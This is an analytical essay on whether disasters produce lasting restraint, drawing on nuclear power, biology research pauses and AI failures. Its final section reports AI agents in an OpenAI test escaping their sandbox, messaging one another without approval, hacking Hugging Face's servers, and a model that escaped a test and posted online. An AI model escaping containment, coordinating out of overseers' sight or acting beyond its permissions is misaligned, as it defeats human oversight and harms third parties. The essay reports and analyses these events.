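Csereklyei's measure avoids part of this problem, because capacity under construction falls soon after utilities stop beginning work on new plants. The measure still shows an effect, so Chernobyl did hold back nuclear power, though probably by less than the sudden change in 1986 suggests.

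### Two conventions in five months

Governments agreed on two treaties within five months of the Chernobyl explosion. One requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them, and the other commits countries to help each other in a radiation emergency.

They could move so quickly largely because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had existed since 1957. The Soviet Union and the Western powers were already members, and its staff knew both how reactors work and how to draft a treaty. The accident had an obvious cause, its fallout reached many countries, and the Soviet leadership was becoming more open, so Chernobyl met the five conditions for an international agreement unusually well.

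The treaties also addressed Soviet secrecy by creating a duty to notify other countries of an accident. The Soviet government had told its neighbours nothing, and workers at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant discovered the fallout from their own radiation readings two days after the accident. Even then, Soviet officials played down the accident and did not give a full account until August. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says that people came to associate nuclear accidents with corruption and a lack of transparency.

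Neither treaty limited the building of reactors. The governments that owned most of the world's reactors would have had to agree to a limit, and to negotiate it at an agency whose purpose was to promote nuclear power. A promise to report accidents required almost nothing of them unless they had one. Western governments could also blame the accident on the Soviet reactor's design, which their own reactors did not share.

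Fukushima has the same rating as Chernobyl, the highest on the international scale for nuclear accidents, but it led only to a non-binding action plan. By then governments already had a duty to warn each other, and most of the harm was inside Japan. An AI disaster could fairly easily produce a treaty like those of 1986, under which governments would promise to tell each other when a dangerous model escaped but would keep building such models.

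The nuclear industry also responded by trying to run reactors more safely. In December 1979, American companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which set standards, inspected plants and compared their performance so that managers would be embarrassed to fall behind. After Chernobyl, operators around the world used it as the model for the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), whose members review each other's plants. The companies had a selfish reason to do this, since an accident at one company's plant could turn the public against all of them.

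Peer review of this kind may well have become a norm among operators, and it has lasted for decades. But the norm is to run reactors carefully, and the companies that follow it want to keep running them.

### Countries that held back and countries that did not

Italy closed all four of its reactors after voters turned against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum. Voters rejected nuclear power again after Fukushima. But ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026) reports that the Italian Senate voted 81 to 51 in September 2026 for a law that prepares the way for new reactors. The law doesn't authorise anyone to build one, and private investors may not want to. In a survey that June, about 55% of Italians supported newer kinds of nuclear plant. Support was strongest among those too young to remember Chernobyl, as one would expect if fear of a disaster lasts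 about a generation.

Germany planned its nuclear exit, often attributed to Fukushima, ten years before the accident. The government agreed on a gradual phase-out with the operators in June 2001, according to Money.pl's *Niemcy popełniły błąd. Żałują decyzji sprzed 25 lat* (2026). A later government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed that decision within months, after Fukushima. The accident therefore revived a policy that already had a large protest movement behind it. Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023, a few months later than planned, even though Russia had cut off most of its gas.

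Some Germans now want the country's reactors back, but none has restarted. World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) reports that a group of former plant managers told the government that reactivation was technically feasible. Euronews' *Kernenergie als Lösung* (2026) reports a similar call from experts that November.

Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima and has been slow to bring them back. Yamaguchi (2026), in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws in Japan's radioactive waste plans*, reports that 15 of the country's 54 reactors have restarted. The latest is at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a plant owned by TEPCO, whose reactors melted down at Fukushima. Japan restarted it during a global oil crisis, and the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, wants to restart more. A shortage of storage for spent fuel may stop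 some of them, since the pools at three plants will be full within five years.

France had 43 reactors in 1985, more than any country except the United States, and it is still investing in new ones. It has little coal or gas of its own, so giving up nuclear power would have meant importing much more fuel. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, a working paper, finds that nuclear investment slowed more after the accident in democracies with large reserves of fossil fuels than in other democracies.

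Ukraine kept its reactors too, even though the Chernobyl accident happened there. It has obtained more than half its electricity from nuclear power, according to the Kennan Institute, a research centre in Washington. The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown, Why Is the Ukrainian Government Pushing Nuclear Energy?* describes how the government began extending the lives of ageing Soviet-era plants. People who lived near the disaster had the most reason to fear another, but they also depended on the electricity.

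China stopped approving new plants after Fukushima and started again the following year. Its demand for electricity was growing fast, and it could build reactors cheaply. Makarin and colleagues say that recent Chinese reactors took four to six years and cost about $2 billion each, while the estimated cost of two reactors in the US state of Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion. Chinese opponents of a plant also have fewer ways to delay it through courts and elections.

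| Country | What it held back from | How long the restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Building or running reactors, from 1987 | About 39 years, until the law of 2026; no new reactor has approval yet |
| Germany | Running reactors, under a decision of 2011 | Still in force after 15 years |
| Finland | Starting new reactors, after Chernobyl | Until 2005, about 19 years |
| Japan | Running its existing reactors, from 2011 | Weakening; 15 of 54 have restarted |
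| United States | Starting new reactors, after 1979 | About 30 years, mostly for economic reasons |
| Sweden | Running reactors after 2010, under a plan that followed a 1980 referendum | The country never completed the phase-out |
| China | Approving new plants, from 2011 | Less than two years |
| France | Nothing comparable | None |

### Reactors for data centres

The United States is reviving three closed nuclear plants, including one at Three Mile Island. The reactor being revived there was undamaged when the one next to it melted in 1979. Its owners ran it until 2019, forty years after the accident, and closed it because its electricity was too expensive.

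Constellation, the current owner, has renamed it the Crane Clean Energy Center and expects to restart it in 2027 with a $1 billion federal loan, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). Microsoft has agreed to buy the power for its data centres. Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026) puts federal lending for the three restarts at up to $4.4 billion. No commercial reactor is known to have returned to service after its owner began decommissioning it.

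Some people still object. The Express' *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses toward 2027 restart* (2026) describes a public meeting about emergency preparedness where officials faced continuing local worries. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told the Associated Press that the plants' owners were not spending enough on safety and that engineers had designed them for the weather of an earlier era. The restart furthest along is at Palisades in Michigan, where the owner began loading fuel in August 2026 but paused when a fuel assembly tilted out of position.

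Despite this, the government has also encouraged new reactors. In 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued its third construction permit of the year for an advanced design (NRC 2026).

### How the restraint does on the four tests

Restraint in Italy and Germany easily outlasted public attention. Italy went almost four decades without reactors, and for most of that time few Italians were probably thinking about Chernobyl. American safety enforcement was less secure. Regulators became stricter after 1979, but The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* says that a Republican Congress targeted the new rules in the 1990s.

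A norm of restraint is tested more severely when countries would gain by breaking it. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, even though they still worked and electricity was expensive. But it could burn coal, import power and build wind farms, so it never had to choose between reactors and blackouts. Italy stopped building reactors but still used nuclear power, because much of the electricity it bought from neighbouring countries came from nuclear plants. Like the chemicals that replaced CFCs, these substitutes made restraint much easier than it would be for a country that gave up frontier AI.

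In the other countries, restraint mostly weakened as electricity became more valuable. Japan restarted its largest plant during an oil crisis, Italy's government cited the energy risks exposed by Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and American technology companies offered to pay extra for carbon-free power. The American plants closed, and are now reopening, for commercial reasons, so they are weak evidence that a norm ever existed there.

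Building a reactor also brings little stigma. Local residents and environmental groups protest, but most governments do not shame France or China for it. When Italy's government proposed a return to nuclear power, it cited energy security and the climate. No international rule forbade the return, so the government did not have to justify breaking one.

One country's restraint also did not bind others. As with the drug laws, this mattered little, because a French reactor posed no military threat to Italy and could even supply it with electricity.

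### Who gained and who paid

Restraint lasted in democracies partly because some people made money from it. Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl, members of the US Congress who received more money from fossil fuel companies were more likely to vote against nuclear power, particularly on close votes. Donations had no similar effect before the accident. Newspapers with more fossil fuel advertising also began to publish more articles critical of nuclear power.

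In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power. They were no more likely than others to raise other public safety issues, so general concern for safety probably doesn't explain the change. Donations and votes can be correlated for other reasons, but the evidence from the two countries supports the same conclusion.

Restraint on frontier AI might have fewer wealthy supporters than restraint on nuclear power did. The most obvious beneficiaries would be workers and businesses that AI threatens to replace, and their interests are more scattered than those of the coal industry in 1986.

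Some economists think the restraint did more harm than the accidents. Without new reactors, countries burned more coal and gas, and the air pollution shortened people's lives. Makarin and colleagues estimate that the slowdown after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide. *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, calls this pollution the accident's deadly legacy.

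If each of the 9,000 people in the WHO estimate lost 20 years of life, the total loss from radiation would be 180,000 years, and the loss from the air pollution would be about 1,800 times as large.

Makarin and colleagues warn readers not to take their figure literally. It attributes to Chernobyl a slowdown that also had other causes, and it leaves out accidents that might have happened at the reactors that were never built. Even if the figure were a hundred times too high, the loss of life from pollution would still be about eighteen times the loss from radiation. A separate study they cite found that closing half of Germany's nuclear plants after Fukushima cost society three to eight billion euros a year, because power companies burned more fossil fuel.

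The slowdown made nuclear power more dangerous in one way, because democracies that had stopped building reactors kept old ones running past their planned retirement dates. Makarin and colleagues found that these reactors were more likely to have accidents. A ban on new AI models could have a similar effect if companies kept selling old models with weaker safeguards because they could not replace them.

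## How biologists have restrained research, with and without a disaster

No one stopped building nuclear reactors out of fear until some had failed, but biologists have sometimes held back before anyone was hurt. They have also seen a pandemic that research may have caused lead only to a disputed ban, which took years. Their history is therefore a good test of whether restraint requires a disaster and whether a disaster is enough to produce it.

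### Asilomar

In the early 1970s molecular biologists learned to join DNA from different species, producing what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg's group at Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, one that causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and Berg dropped the plan. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* points out that many people doing such work were biochemists, who had less experience of biological hazards than microbiologists.

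In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* and *Nature* that asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, one kind would have produced self-copying DNA with genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins. The other would have combined self-copying DNA with DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. Nobody had fallen ill, but the signatories were worried because they knew so little about the risks, as the history *A Controversy On Tape* describes.

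The general pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 150 people, mostly scientists but also lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk, but that researchers should still put off a few of the most dangerous experiments.

As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the pause. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and the people who ran them mostly knew one another. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes how the European Molecular Biology Organization helped develop guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic. Scientists also lost little by waiting seven months when their competitors were waiting too. Even so, some people thought the drawbacks of caution were too great. At an earlier meeting in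 1973, Francis Black of Yale warned that precautions would slow cancer research and said "it behooves us to accept some risk" (quoted in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*).

In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, turned the Asilomar conclusions into guidelines that its grantees had to follow. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier work at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied it. Congress considered several bills, but scientists lobbied against them and none passed. Years of experiments revealed no harm, and from 1978 NIH repeatedly relaxed its guidelines. By the early 1980s most recombinant DNA work needed only ordinary precautions. In 1982 the FDA approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

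The guidelines are still in force, though NIH (2026) proposed in August to replace them with a policy that would cover all biohazards and remove unnecessary requirements for low-risk research.

Asilomar is good evidence that a profession can pause research without a disaster, but much weaker evidence that it would give up a line of research for good. The scientists always meant the pause to be temporary, and they sensibly dropped most of the restrictions once the danger looked smaller. The lasting result was a habit of assessing risk before an experiment, which makes scientists work carefully but does not stop the work.

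The scientists' agreement also did not cover the military. A month after the meeting, the Biological Weapons Convention came into effect. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that individual scientists organised Asilomar, whereas governments negotiated the convention. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly built an enormous germ weapons programme that used the new genetic techniques.

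### Jesse Gelsinger and gene therapy

The organisers of Asilomar had also kept altering people's genes off the agenda. Doctors began treating patients with added genes in 1990, and a volunteer in a gene therapy trial died in 1999.

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of an inherited liver disorder, which diet and drugs kept under control. He joined a University of Pennsylvania trial that tested doses of a gene therapy. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* says he stood to gain little from the trial but wanted to help others. Researchers used a modified virus to carry a working gene into his liver. His immune system reacted violently, and he died four days later. Two monkeys had earlier suffered similar fatal liver damage, according to *CRISPR Gene Therapy*, and federal investigators found that the researchers had not properly warned volunteers. The trial's leader also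 held shares in a company with an interest in the work.

The case had a sympathetic victim, a clear cause and somebody to blame. In January 2000 the FDA stopped all human trials at the institute that had run Gelsinger's trial, and regulators tightened their oversight of the field. But they did not ban gene therapy, and researchers elsewhere continued to work on it.

A second shock came in 2002. A French trial had successfully used gene therapy to treat children born without a working immune system, but two of them then developed a disease like leukaemia. *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update*, a 2009 review, recounts that the FDA halted American trials using the same kind of virus in blood stem cells in January 2003 and eased the halt that April. Most children with this disorder die very young without treatment, so regulators had good reason to let some trials resume despite the risk of leukaemia.

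The field nevertheless struggled for years. Investors left, and the 2009 review still described gene therapy as experimental and not very successful. The FDA approved its first gene therapies in 2017, eighteen years after Gelsinger's death. *Small populations, big impact*, an October 2026 review, argues that reactions to bad news were sometimes disproportionate and delayed treatments for patients with few alternatives.

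Fear explains only part of that delay. Gene therapy had already made little progress in the nine years before Gelsinger died. *20 Years of Legislation* dates the recovery from about 2007, when safer viruses for carrying genes became available, and lists approved treatments for blindness, blood disorders and cancer. Both regulators and a technical problem had held researchers back, and activity returned once researchers had solved enough of the technical problem.

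A later death had much less effect. In 2022 a 27-year-old man with muscular dystrophy died of an immune reaction to the virus in a treatment based on the gene-editing tool CRISPR, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). The next year the FDA approved the first CRISPR treatment, for sickle cell disease. By then gene therapy had saved patients' lives, and one death no longer put the whole field in doubt. Researchers still had a duty to protect volunteers after attitudes changed, because the FDA can stop a trial.

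### He Jiankui and edited embryos

Gelsinger's treatment could not have affected any children he might have had. An edit to an embryo, however, can reach every cell, including future eggs or sperm, and so pass to later generations. Scientists debated embryo editing much as they had debated recombinant DNA, with informal talks, a published call for restraint and then a large conference in 2015. They came to accept laboratory research on embryos but not starting a pregnancy with an edited one.

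The US Congress reinforced that line the same year by adding a provision, called a rider, to a spending bill. The rider, about 100 words long, forbids the FDA to consider proposals for trials with edited embryos, and Congress has renewed it every year.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. China also changed its law, according to a talk by the Stanford law professor Hank Greely that Foong (2025) summarises in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing*. In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists called for a global moratorium. That spring a congressional subcommittee left the rider out of its draft spending bill, but the full committee restored it within weeks.

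The announcement of the gene-edited twins frightened people, but it was not a disaster, since nobody has shown that the twins suffered visible harm. It also did not create the norm against editing babies. Most scientists already thought this was wrong, so they could condemn it within hours. Germany's use of chlorine in 1915 also broke an existing promise, but other armies copied it. Unlike those armies, rival laboratories did not need to copy the act to defend themselves.

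The companies that appeared in 2025 tested the norm more seriously. Cathy Tie, a biotech entrepreneur, launched one called Manhattan Project and told NPR (2025), "We want to be the company that does this in the light". Bootstrap Bio made intelligence part of its pitch. The chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase has invested in a third company, Preventive. Preventive's co-founder Lucas Harrington calls preventive gene editing potentially "one of the most important health technologies of the century" (quoted in Piquard, 2026, *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies*).

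Supporters' best argument for embryo editing concerns couples who are certain to pass on a serious disease. Most people with a faulty gene can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one, but a few couples produce no healthy embryos. Undark cites an estimate that editing could help with fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. Demand would be greater elsewhere, because perhaps thousands of couples in sub-Saharan Africa are certain to pass on sickle cell mutations. The biologist Max Berry told a 2025 meeting in Berkeley that the small numbers meant editing was really for enhancement, such as making children taller or cleverer. If Berry is right, the norm has not yet been put to its hardest test, because few people have so far lost anything by giving up embryo editing.

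Gene therapists opposed edited babies before Tie announced the company. In May 2025, three of their organisations called for a ten-year global moratorium in the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025). They argued that nobody could yet make the edits safely and that patients had no compelling need for them. The call has no legal force, according to BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*. That November, in response to news reports about commercial embryo editing, the same organisations asked regulators, funders and journals to deny legitimacy to anyone who went ahead, according to ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). They also had their own field to protect, since a damaged baby could turn the public against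 treatments that already work. Greely objected to Silicon Valley's habit of breaking things because in this case "the things you are breaking are babies", as quoted in Stein's *The quest to create genetically modified babies is getting a reboot* (2025).

Two of the three companies had closed by the spring of 2026 because of money problems and internal conflict, according to a report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. Tie then founded another, Origin Genomics, and promised in its launch statement to work only in the United States under independent ethical review. The promise suggests that Tie thought the norm still mattered. Stein (2026) reports in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that in September the company was still testing its technology on cells and trying to show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

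Researchers have ways around the line, however. Undark cites a Wall Street Journal report that Preventive has considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates. He Jiankui is out of prison and has vowed to resume work on edited babies. The American rider lapses if Congress fails to renew it, but the FDA would also have to accept the safety evidence. In Stanford FSI's *A Q&A with Hank Greely*, Greely expects neither the lapse nor the FDA's acceptance soon. Private licences are another obstacle. The Broad Institute licenses newer and more precise editing tools but forbids using them to make heritable changes in people.

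### The pause in pathogen research

Some researchers alter viruses or bacteria in ways that could make them spread more easily or cause worse disease, hoping to learn which natural strains to fear. The term "gain-of-function research" usually refers to this work. After two teams made bird flu able to pass between mammals, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in January 2012, and it lasted a year. As at Asilomar, a small group of scientists stopped voluntarily, although nobody had been hurt.

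In the summer of 2014, workers at a US government laboratory learned that they might have been exposed to live anthrax, and staff elsewhere found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. Nobody fell ill, but in October the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous, and asked researchers to pause those already under way. Some projects later got exemptions.

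Dillon and Tinsley found that near misses often make people less careful, but these accidents led to more caution. One likely reason is that White House officials, who had no experiments of their own to protect, decided what the accidents meant.

NIH lifted the funding pause in December 2017, after just over three years, and let projects go ahead if a government panel thought the benefits justified the risks. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects before the pandemic. Because the pause relied on control over government funding, it was equally easy to impose and to end, and it never bound researchers who used private or foreign money.

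### A pandemic without an agreed cause

COVID-19 has killed at least seven million people by official counts. If it came from a laboratory, it was by far the worst research accident in history. But people still disagree about its origin, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026). Some suspect that scientists engineered the virus, while others think the evidence points to wild or farmed animals.

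Official bodies also disagree about the origin of COVID-19. In January 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely. That June an advisory group to the World Health Organization said most of the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but it could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not supplied the information it needed.

This uncertainty weakened the response, and the two explanations also support opposite remedies. People who blame a laboratory will want to stop experiments that make viruses more dangerous, while those who blame the animal trade will want to control the trade and may want more research on animal viruses to prepare for the next pandemic. China banned eating wild land animals in February 2020, but its government rejects the laboratory explanation, so the pandemic gave it no reason to join a ban on risky research.

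In principle, people can act without settling the cause. If there is a 20% chance that research caused a pandemic that killed seven million people, the expected toll from research is 1.4 million deaths, which would justify considerable caution. Supporters of the research can answer that it might also prevent a pandemic, so stopping it has an expected toll too, and neither side can show that its figure is larger.

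A norm also depends on people agreeing about who did wrong, and in this case they did not. In the United States, Republicans became much more likely than Democrats to believe in a laboratory leak. Scientists who defended their field against accusations they thought false had reason to resist new limits, because accepting them could look like admitting guilt. An AI-assisted pandemic would probably start a similar dispute. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) devotes a chapter to attribution as a way to deter attacks. Attribution matters just as much for what governments do after an attack.

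### The American funding ban

In May 2025, five years after the pandemic began and with one side of that quarrel now in power, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists the May and June 2025 notices that carried out the order. Huxiu reports that the government suspended 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

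A permanent policy followed in July 2026. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called it the first explicit prohibition on such work. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for experiments that would have any of seven results, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, if they could also seriously harm society. An independent panel must review borderline projects. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

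The ban covers all pathogens instead of a fixed list, so whether an experiment is forbidden depends on what might happen if it went wrong, and experts can disagree about that. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, told Huxiu's source that the policy could prove too lenient or too strict in practice. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks it is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a representative of American microbiologists argues that the government should pay for safer laboratories instead of prohibiting research that could help prevent illness.

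The policy also states that stopping privately funded work would require legislation. It encourages other countries to give up the research but cannot make them. Since it rests on an executive order, a later president could withdraw it without Congress. COVID-19 did contribute to a strict rule, but many of the people bound by that rule think it reflects their opponents' version of events, so it is a poor start for a norm.

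One part of the policy withholds money from work to create "mirror" organisms, which would be built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules and might threaten natural life. Nobody has made one. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards making them, warned that the research should not go ahead unless someone could show it was safe. Scientists still disagree about whether a ban is premature, but the warning led to a funding ban in under two years, without an accident or an argument about blame.

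### What made restraint hold

Biologists did not need a disaster to restrain research. They paused recombinant DNA and bird flu research before either had hurt anyone, and they opposed edited pregnancies before anyone had tried one. A disaster also did not guarantee restraint, since people argued about what to restrain even after COVID-19 killed millions.

At Asilomar, restraint depended mainly on a small profession whose members could see what their competitors were doing. This kind of restraint works badly once outsiders bring their own money, as they have with embryo editing. The US government used its control of funding to stop pathogen research in 2014 and again in 2025, but only among people who needed its money. The FDA could also regulate trials run by private companies, which is one reason the protections introduced after Gelsinger's death lasted.

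The line against starting pregnancies with edited embryos has the best claim to be a norm of restraint. It is easy to recognise because an edited embryo is either placed in a womb or not. Researchers have plenty of other work they can do without crossing it, and most of the people best placed to cross it do not want others to. AI companies would find it harder to agree on such a line because a dangerous model may differ from a useful one only in degree, and the companies closest to building a dangerous model fund their own research.

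## What visible AI failures have changed so far

AI companies have already had several public failures, though none harmful enough to count as an AI disaster. The older ones, in driverless cars and police facial recognition, are better evidence about whether restraint lasts than anything from 2026, because public reaction to them has had years to fade.

### Driverless cars

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a dark road. The employee who should have been watching the road was streaming a television programme on a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian. Arizona's governor barred Uber from testing in the state. In December 2020 Uber sold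 the division, which was losing a lot of money in any case.

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a human driver there hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her too and dragged her about six metres while pulling over. California's regulator suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and accused the company of misrepresenting what had happened. General Motors gave up on the taxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on them.

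Each accident helped to end one company's programme, but the technology spread anyway. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a taxi service in the same part of Arizona nine months after Herzberg's death. In February 2026 it said it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. The month before, one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The taxi service continued after federal officials opened an investigation.

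Regulators could punish Uber or Cruise without giving up driverless cars, because a competitor was ready to build them. Waymo could also reasonably argue for continuing, as its published crash data suggested its cars injured fewer people per mile than human drivers did. Since 2021, companies have had to report crashes to the federal road safety agency, but that rule only makes them operate more carefully.

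### Police facial recognition

In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a blurry shop video. The *New York Times* reported the case that June. By then IBM had already stopped selling general facial recognition software, Amazon had begun a one-year ban on police use of its version, and Microsoft had promised not to sell the technology to American police until Congress passed a law regulating it. The companies were mainly reacting to protests over the police murder of George Floyd, which did not involve AI.

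Amazon later made its pause indefinite, and Microsoft has kept its promise. Neither gave up much, because police were a small part of their business. Congress never passed the law, and police forces bought from specialists like Clearview AI, which had made no such promise.

San Francisco, Boston and Portland, Oregon, banned their own police from using facial recognition in 2019 and 2020, and the bans remain in force in 2026. New Orleans passed a ban in December 2020 but let police use the technology again in 2022, when violent crime was rising. Virginia also replaced a near-total ban on local police use with conditions in 2022. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin had got around their cities' bans by asking neighbouring forces to run searches for them. The federal government never adopted a ban, and its immigration agents now carry a facial recognition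 app on their phones.

Some of the restraint lasted after the public stopped paying attention, but it held up less well where police had a strong reason to break it. The bans also never covered most of the people who wanted to use the technology.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had set to work on a hacking test escaped the isolated environment they were meant to stay in and broke into Hugging Face. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

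METR's figures cover only part of the episode. As Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out, OpenAI asked METR and another group, Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The agents had already begun leaving each other unapproved messages in May.

Some OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble. In late May, one team noticed agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. This resembles the carelessness that Dillon and Tinsley found after near misses. It may also have been ordinary bad communication, since the managers who handled a security incident in early July apparently did not know what the first team had seen.

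OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026), calls the intrusion a "warning shot" for both the company and the world. OpenAI said it had delayed some of its training and was isolating its tests better, restricting internet access and spending much more on monitoring what its models do. It also said it would pace the growth of its models' abilities when safeguards fell behind. OpenAI made these changes voluntarily and decided how much to reveal. According to the newsletter Platformer, no American rule required it to publish this much detail.

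People still disagreed about whom to blame. Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep said that humans had designed the experiment and decided to keep it running after the warnings (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI*). Someone who takes this view will probably want OpenAI to run its tests better, and may see no reason for anyone to stop building such models.

### Why this intrusion drew attention

The Hugging Face intrusion did much less harm than an earlier attack that few people heard about. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and electoral authorities. The attacker stole hundreds of millions of records, some of them about victims of domestic violence. The Digital Spirits newsletter essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?* calls this attack badly under-reported and asks why the Hugging Face intrusion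 was different.

The essay attributes the difference in attention mostly to how the incidents were presented. OpenAI had the authority to make people listen, and it told them that the intrusion mattered. The details of the Mexican attack came from less well-known security companies, and Anthropic never issued a separate public alert about it. Anthropic had also reported in April, deep inside a 244-page document, that its Mythos model had got out of a test environment and posted on public web pages without instructions to do so.

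| Event | Who directed it | Harm to outsiders | How people learned of it | Political reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking campaign reported in November 2025 | Chinese state hackers | Several successful break-ins | Special report by Anthropic, front-page news | One hearing, shared with other topics |
| Attack on Mexican agencies | An attacker using two chatbots | Hundreds of millions of stolen records | Smaller security companies | Very little |
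| Mythos escape, reported in April 2026 | Nobody told the model to post online | None reported | Long technical document | Very little |
| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | Nobody | Break-in at another company | Announcements by both companies | Bills, letters and investigations |

Presentation cannot be the full explanation, because the hacking campaign of November 2025 was presented prominently. Anthropic announced that hackers had used Claude to automate 80–90% of the work, and newspapers put the story on their front pages. By the essay's own account, the urgency was gone within a month. Congress held one hearing, which also covered quantum computing and cloud computing.

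A better explanation is that nobody had ordered the attack on Hugging Face. In the 2025 campaign, people could blame Chinese hackers and think of Claude as their tool. In July 2026 there was no human attacker, so people had to blame either the models or the company that built them. The Mythos escape had no human attacker either, but it also had no victim to complain. Four events are too few to show how much each difference mattered.

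The intrusion also soon stopped looking like an isolated accident. Anthropic checked its records and found three cases in which its models had hacked outsiders during tests, and Meta disclosed another on 6 August. American officials were already nervous. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Kahn and Forlini that the incident alone might not lead to regulation, but that Mythos had alarmed policymakers only a few months earlier.

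### From the kill-switch bill to the Senate talks

Members of the House unveiled a bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Neither company involved asked for new rules. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wanted more AI models without restrictions, because American models had refused to help the company analyse the attack and it had used a Chinese one instead.

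OpenAI did not seem especially chastened. In the last week of July, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington to press for a quick rollout of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to Altman asking for a briefing. The same day, fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its data about the incident and accused it of releasing an experimental AI without reasonable controls. Later that month Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company. The attorneys general mattered because they could act without waiting for Congress, and because they belonged to the president's party, which mostly opposed new rules.

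METR published its findings at the end of August, and interest revived as alarmed readers shared them online. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. In a post that received more than 100 million views, he accused the two companies of caring more about beating each other than about acting responsibly (PBS, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, called the risk "scary as hell".

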